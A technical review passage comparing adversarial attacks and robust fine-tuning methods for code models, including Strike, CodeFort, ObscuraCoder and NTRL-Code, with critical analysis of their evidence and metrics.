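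A new attack could succeed more than 10% of the time despite Strike's scores of about 90% on clone detection. When Zhang and colleagues reran MHM on their hardened models, it still succeeded about half the time, although those models were older and the task was different.

The columns also contain different programs, because each includes only those that its attack can break. Stronger attacks therefore have more programs in their columns. A model that scores 95% in one column and 85% in another isn't necessarily more robust to the first attack. Comparing models within a column is safer, because they are all tested on the same examples.

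### Do Strike's rewrites preserve behaviour?

A language model can make mistakes when rewriting code, so Duan and colleagues check each edit against rules for its type. When the edit adds dead code, for example, the original statements must remain unchanged and the new lines must not assign to existing variables. In Strike, an attack counts as successful only if it passes these checks.

Renaming passed the checks in 99.58% of cases, dead-code insertion in 98.72% and reordering in 97.91%. Replacing control structures was harder to verify. It passed in 92.64% of cases and failed in 1.83%, and the checks were inconclusive for the rest.

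The evidence is stronger for vulnerability detection, where the dataset is Juliet, a suite of C test programs. Duan and colleagues compiled and ran the original and rewritten versions. They obtained a reliable result for about 88% of eligible cases, and in 98.4% to 98.8% of those, depending on the model, the rewritten program matched the original. A match meant the same output for safe programs, but only the same category of failure for vulnerable ones.

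Duan and colleagues excluded the other 12% of cases because they would not compile or run. These may include programs that a rewrite had broken, so excluding them could make this rate look better than it is.

The paper also gives, without explanation, the same training, validation and test sizes for Juliet, and the same 63.76% accuracy for CodeBERT, as Yang and colleagues had reported for functions from FFmpeg and Qemu. This makes it unclear whether the vulnerability results come from Juliet, and the execution tests depend on the programs being from Juliet.

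For clone detection and summarisation, nobody ran the rewritten programs. The evidence that they behave like the originals consists of the rule checks, similarity scores and ratings by 12 programmers. These make gross errors unlikely, but a rewritten loop can look natural and still handle an edge case differently. The faulty transformations that Hort and colleagues found are a good reason for caution.

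### Is the mixture responsible?

Strike-trained models usually did better than models trained on renaming alone, including on renaming attacks. Mixing edit families does not by itself explain this lead, because CODA also mixes them and its results were much weaker. With CodeT5 on clone detection, CODA training protected less well against ITGen and BeamAttack than training on any renaming-only attack. Strike training also beat CODA training on CODA's own examples for both models in both classification tables.

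One possible explanation is the strength of the examples. On clone detection, Strike fooled the original models on an average of 35.5% of inputs, compared with 24.6% for CODA and 20.7% for ITGen. On vulnerability detection, Strike succeeded on 98.5%, CODA on 93.3% and ALERT on between 50% and 76%, depending on the model. Every attack supplied the same number of training examples, but more of Strike's had actually fooled the model. Ramakrishnan and colleagues had already found that searching for harmful edits can matter more than which types of edit are included.

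Variety in the training examples may also matter. Strike's language model writes new code for each block, while its renaming stage draws on names from dissimilar programs. A defender could get much of that variety from a single kind of rewrite. On BeamAttack's examples, CodeGPT did 20 points better when trained with Strike than with BeamAttack. Structural edits probably don't explain that lead, since those examples contain only renamings. Stronger or more varied names seem more likely to have helped.

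Training on a mixture of renaming and structural edits probably helps against mixed attacks. On Strike's clone examples, CODA training was 12.7 points better than the average renaming-only training with CodeGPT, and 5.3 points better with CodeT5. CODA's attack success rate was only slightly higher than ITGen's, so its structural edits are a reasonable explanation for the gain. But with CodeT5, BeamAttack training, which included no structural edits, came within about two points of CODA training on both mixed attacks.

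Duan and colleagues built one version of Strike without the structural stage and another without renaming, but used them only to measure attack success. Fine-tuning one model on each version, with the same number of successful examples as the full attack, would be a much clearer test because it would separate the effect of combining renaming with structural edits from that of stronger examples. Both versions of the attack would then need to be rerun against each model. Strike also works with GPT-5-nano in place of OpenChat-3.5, so the same experiment could check whether the protection extends to structural edits written by a different language model.

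## Robust fine-tuning of models that write code

Most of the models discussed so far choose a label or write a few words about a program. A generator writes the program itself, so researchers can run its output against tests, which measure success more reliably than the BLEU scores used for Strike's summaries. Robustness also means something different for a generator, because the correct answer to an edited prompt may differ from the correct answer to the original.

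### Four ways to edit a prompt

Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ReCode*, built a benchmark that edits the prompts of existing Python problems. A prompt contains a function name and a description, sometimes followed by the first half of a solution. Here is an invented one:

```python
def add_prices(prices):
    """Return the sum of all the prices."""
    result = 0
    for price in prices:
```

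The model should continue with `result += price` and `return result`. ReCode has four groups of edits:

| Group | Examples | Attack family |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Typos, synonyms, a change of tense | None |
| Function name | `add_prices` becomes `addPrices` | Identifier renaming |
| Code syntax | Rename `result`, insert a dead branch, turn `for` into `while` | Renaming, dead code and structural rewrites |
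| Layout | Add blank lines, split a long line | Formatting change |

The first two groups edit prompts that contain none of the solution. The other two edit prompts that contain half of it, so they have a higher clean score.

A classifier can often resist renaming by relying less on names, but a generator has to keep track of them. If an edit renames `result` to `total`, the model must write `total += price`, because its old answer, `result += price`, would make the program crash.

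The usual score, pass@1, estimates how often a single generated program passes all its tests. Wang and colleagues make this stricter. They create $s$ randomly edited versions of each prompt and have the model answer all of them $n$ times. If $r_s(x)$ is the number of rounds in which every answer to problem $x$ is correct, the robust pass rate and the relative drop are

$$\text{RP}_s@1 = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{r_s(x)}{n}\right], \qquad \text{RD}_s@1 = \frac{\text{pass@1} - \text{RP}_s@1}{\text{pass@1}}$$

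A model that independently solved each of ten edited prompts 90% of the time would solve all ten 35% of the time. *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation* (2025) uses five edited prompts and also counts cases where the model solves only some of them. Because ReCode's edits are random, the score is weak evidence of how well a model would withstand a determined attacker.

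### How CodeFort trains a generator

In *CodeFort*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned three CodeGen models, with 350 million, 2 billion and 6 billion parameters. They used edits from all four ReCode groups, applying up to two random edits to a quarter of the training examples. They ruled out adversarial training because one existing attack could need at least 4,096 runs of the model for each input.

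Ordinary data augmentation has a drawback here. A generator learns to predict every token in its training files, so training on files with dead code may teach it to write dead code. CodeFort leaves such tokens out of the loss. If $F$ is the set of unnatural tokens that an edit introduced, the loss on an edited program $\tilde{x}$ is

$$-\sum_{i \notin F} \log p(\tilde{x}_i \mid \tilde{x}_{<i})$$

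The model still receives the dead code as context, but training doesn't push it to produce any.

CodeFort adds edited programs to the training batch and keeps the originals. A penalty discourages differences between the probability distributions the model predicts before and after an edit, at the tokens the edit didn't change. Another penalty discourages the predictions from changing when a tenth of the variable and function names are hidden.

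Zhang and colleagues compared this with a control model fine-tuned on the same code without edits. The Strike experiments had no such control. The table shows the 6-billion-parameter model's robust pass rate, in per cent, over ten edited versions of each prompt.

| Edit group | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Data augmentation | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 12.8 | 20.2 | 20.5 | 23.1 |
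| Function name | 14.4 | 22.2 | 21.9 | 22.5 |
| Code syntax | 2.2 | 2.6 | 27.7 | 27.7 |
| Layout | 25.5 | 35.8 | 42.2 | 44.9 |

For descriptions and function names, most of the improvement came from ordinary fine-tuning. Averaged over the three model sizes, the full method beat the control by 3.3 points on descriptions, 0.9 on function names, 17.9 on syntax and 5.7 on layout. Its average clean score was 1.7 points below the control's for the largest model and 1.3 below for the middle one, but 1.0 above for the smallest.

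The largest model gained an average of 7.9 points from simple augmentation, compared with 9.4 from the full method. But random edits barely helped code2seq, so whether training needs to search for harmful edits seems to depend on the model, the task or how strict the test is.

### Nearly all the syntax gain is against dead code

A model must handle every edit in a group to score, so the most harmful edit largely determines the result. The scores for individual edits, again for the largest model, give a very different picture of the syntax group:

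| Edit | Ordinary fine-tuning | Full method |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5 | 53.2 |
| Dead code | 3.3 | 41.2 |
| Loop conversion | 50.4 | 50.8 |
| Swapped operands | 51.5 | 51.6 |
| Variable renamed with CodeBERT's suggestion | 49.1 | 49.4 |
| Variable renamed to random characters | 37.1 | 36.0 |
| Blank lines (layout group) | 39.7 | 48.6 |

In one of CodeFort's examples, a half-written function checks whether all the numbers in a list are different. The edit adds the dead branch `if False: return True` just after that check. The control model continued with `return False`, as if the dead branch had already returned `True` for lists that pass the check. The robustly trained model returned `True` if the numbers were all different and `False` otherwise.

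Blank lines lowered the control model's score by almost 15 points, although added white space had barely affected the vulnerability detectors. Loop conversion and swapped operands had little effect to begin with.

Renaming a variable to random characters lowered the control's score by 17 points, and the full method recovered none of that loss. This is surprising because the training included renaming and one of the penalties was designed for it. The middle-sized model also lost about a point under this edit. The smallest gained a point, but its clean score rose by almost two.

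The same training raised the largest model's score under dead code by 38 points. If that robustness had carried over, we would expect some improvement under renaming too, unless the other training edits cancelled it out. The function-name results are also evidence against this carry-over. The developers suggest that function-name edits were too rare in the training data, but if so, the far more common edits from the other groups did almost nothing to make up for it.

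Zhang and colleagues provide indirect evidence, because they trained on every group of edits that they tested. Their ablations, run on the smallest model, change the loss but never leave out a group. In one, they used batch augmentation and the hidden-name penalty for edits such as renaming, but kept the simple augmentation loss for description edits. The score on description edits rose from 7.5% to 8.4%. With 1,138 problems, the standard error of either score is about 0.8 points, so this rise is not good evidence of transfer.

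### Pre-training on renamed programs

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to fine-tune a large code-generating model on one family of program rewrites and test it on another, although a recent one could easily have gone unnoticed. *CREME* (2025) edits a model's weights to make it more robust, but tests it on new prompts with the same type of perturbation.

Paul, Yang and colleagues (2025) come closer in *ObscuraCoder*, where they train models from scratch on code that includes renamed programs. Placeholders such as `VAR_0` replace the names of variables, functions and classes, and the models learn to translate between the original and renamed versions in both directions. About a quarter of the samples also have renamed imports, which can break the program. The models have between 255 million and 2.8 billion parameters, and each has a control model of the same size trained on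 the same number of tokens.

The table compares the largest model with its control. The last row is the average pass@1 on unedited problems in five programming languages.

| Test | Control | Trained on renamed code | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout edits | 34.7 | 45.3 | 31% |
| Syntax edits | 26.2 | 36.0 | 37% |
| Function-name edits | 14.7 | 20.1 | 37% |
| Unedited problems | 16.7 | 23.6 | 41% |

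These results don't show that training on renaming gave any specific protection against other edits. The improvement in the layout row may be transfer from renaming to formatting, or the model may simply have become better at writing code. It also solved 41% more of the unedited problems, a larger relative increase than under any of the edits, though this comparison is rough because the unedited problems use different prompts and mostly different languages.

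### Fine-tuning on edited descriptions

Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (February 2026) train on one kind of edit and test on another in *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks via Fine-tuning*, but they edit only the natural-language description of the task. They don't rename variables, insert dead code or alter a program's structure, so their results can't show whether robustness to one of these kinds of program rewrite carries over to another.

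The study used nine edits at three levels. Character-level edits add typos, swap letters or change their case. Word-level edits insert synonyms, replace words with synonyms or change word endings. Sentence-level edits change the tense, or translate the text into another language and back. The training data were 30,087 programming instructions with solutions. The fine-tuned models were CodeGen-2B, StarCoderBase-1B and 3B, DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B and CodeLlama-7B, the last at two levels of numerical precision.

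These are the average pass@1 scores on HumanEval:

| Model | Unedited descriptions | Edited descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 26.1 | 6.2 |
| Fine-tuned on unedited descriptions | 30.9 | 26.3 |
| Fine-tuned on edited descriptions | 29.9 | 26.8 |

Ordinary fine-tuning produced nearly all the improvement. Training on edited descriptions raised the score under perturbation by half a point and lowered the score on clean prompts by one point. The benefit looks larger when measured by the relative drop, which fell from 12.8% to 8.2%, partly because the clean score was lower.

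The scores on edited prompts before fine-tuning are suspiciously low. Sentence-level edits reduced StarCoderBase-1B's score from 15.3% to 3.4%, while similar edits lowered the score of CodeFort's largest control model by at most 1.2 points, even with the stricter scoring. The models differ, but the edited prompts may also have had some other feature, such as an unfamiliar format, that any fine-tuning would have helped with.

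Liu and colleagues give a full matrix only for StarCoderBase-1B:

| Fine-tuned on | Clean | Character edits | Word edits | Sentence edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited descriptions | 21.3 | 14.3 | 18.4 | 18.9 |
| Character edits | 17.9 | 15.6 | 15.2 | 16.6 |
| Word edits | 17.1 | 14.5 | 16.5 | 16.8 |
| Sentence edits | 20.7 | 15.2 | 17.6 | 20.0 |
| All three | 20.2 | 16.6 | 18.5 | 19.2 |

Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, character-level training lowered scores by 3.2 points under word-level edits and 2.3 points under sentence-level edits. These drops could be negative transfer, but they could also be noise, because the test has only 161 problems and a score near 16% has a standard error of almost three points. Word-level training did worse than ordinary fine-tuning against word-level edits, so a transfer ratio for those edits would be meaningless.

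As in the Strike experiments, the ratio depends heavily on the baseline. Measured from the model before fine-tuning, character-level training has a transfer ratio of 0.80 to sentence-level edits. But ordinary fine-tuning without edits would have a ratio of 0.93, measured the same way.

The relative drop can also mislead. Under sentence-level edits, the drop was 1.75% after word-level training and 11.27% after ordinary fine-tuning, yet the model with ordinary fine-tuning solved more of the edited problems (18.9% against 16.8%). The word-trained model lost less only because its clean score was lower.

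Training on character, word and sentence edits together gave the best score on character and word edits and the second best on sentence edits. It beat ordinary fine-tuning by only 0.1 to 2.3 points on these edits, and scored 1.1 points lower on unedited inputs. In separate tests across the models, Liu and colleagues found the best balance between robustness and performance on unedited inputs when 50% to 70% of the training examples were edited.

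### Reinforcement learning on noisy descriptions

Yang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Code LLMs*, also edit only descriptions. Their method, NTRL-Code, needs neither clean descriptions nor correct solutions. For each noisy description, it works as follows:

1. The model tries to correct the description.
2. It writes 64 programs from the corrected version. NTRL-Code groups programs whose syntax trees match once placeholders replace their names, and takes one from the largest group as the target.
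3. The model writes 32 programs from the noisy description. Each receives a reward, half of it for similarity to the target, a quarter for containing a code block and a quarter for avoiding repetition.
4. Reinforcement learning makes high-reward programs more likely.

NTRL-Code never runs the programs during training, so the training target may be wrong. Training and testing on the same type of noise still raised pass@1 by an average of 4.0 points for DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, 3.5 for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B and 3.0 for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

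Yang and colleagues tested transfer only on the smallest model, training it on paragraph-level rewording and testing it on the other two types of noise. HumanEval has 164 problems, so it's easy to convert the gains into problems solved:

| Test noise | Before training | Trained on paragraph noise | Trained on the test noise | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character-level | 53.0 | 53.7 (1 more problem) | 55.5 (4 more) | 0.25 |
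| Word-level | 54.3 | 56.1 (3 more problems) | 59.1 (8 more) | 0.38 |

Both ratios are positive, but a different result on a single problem would change the first to 0 or 0.5. The model also practised on the same HumanEval problems during training, though without their solutions. Without a control trained the same way on clean descriptions, we can't tell whether the gains came from robustness to noise or from practice on those problems.
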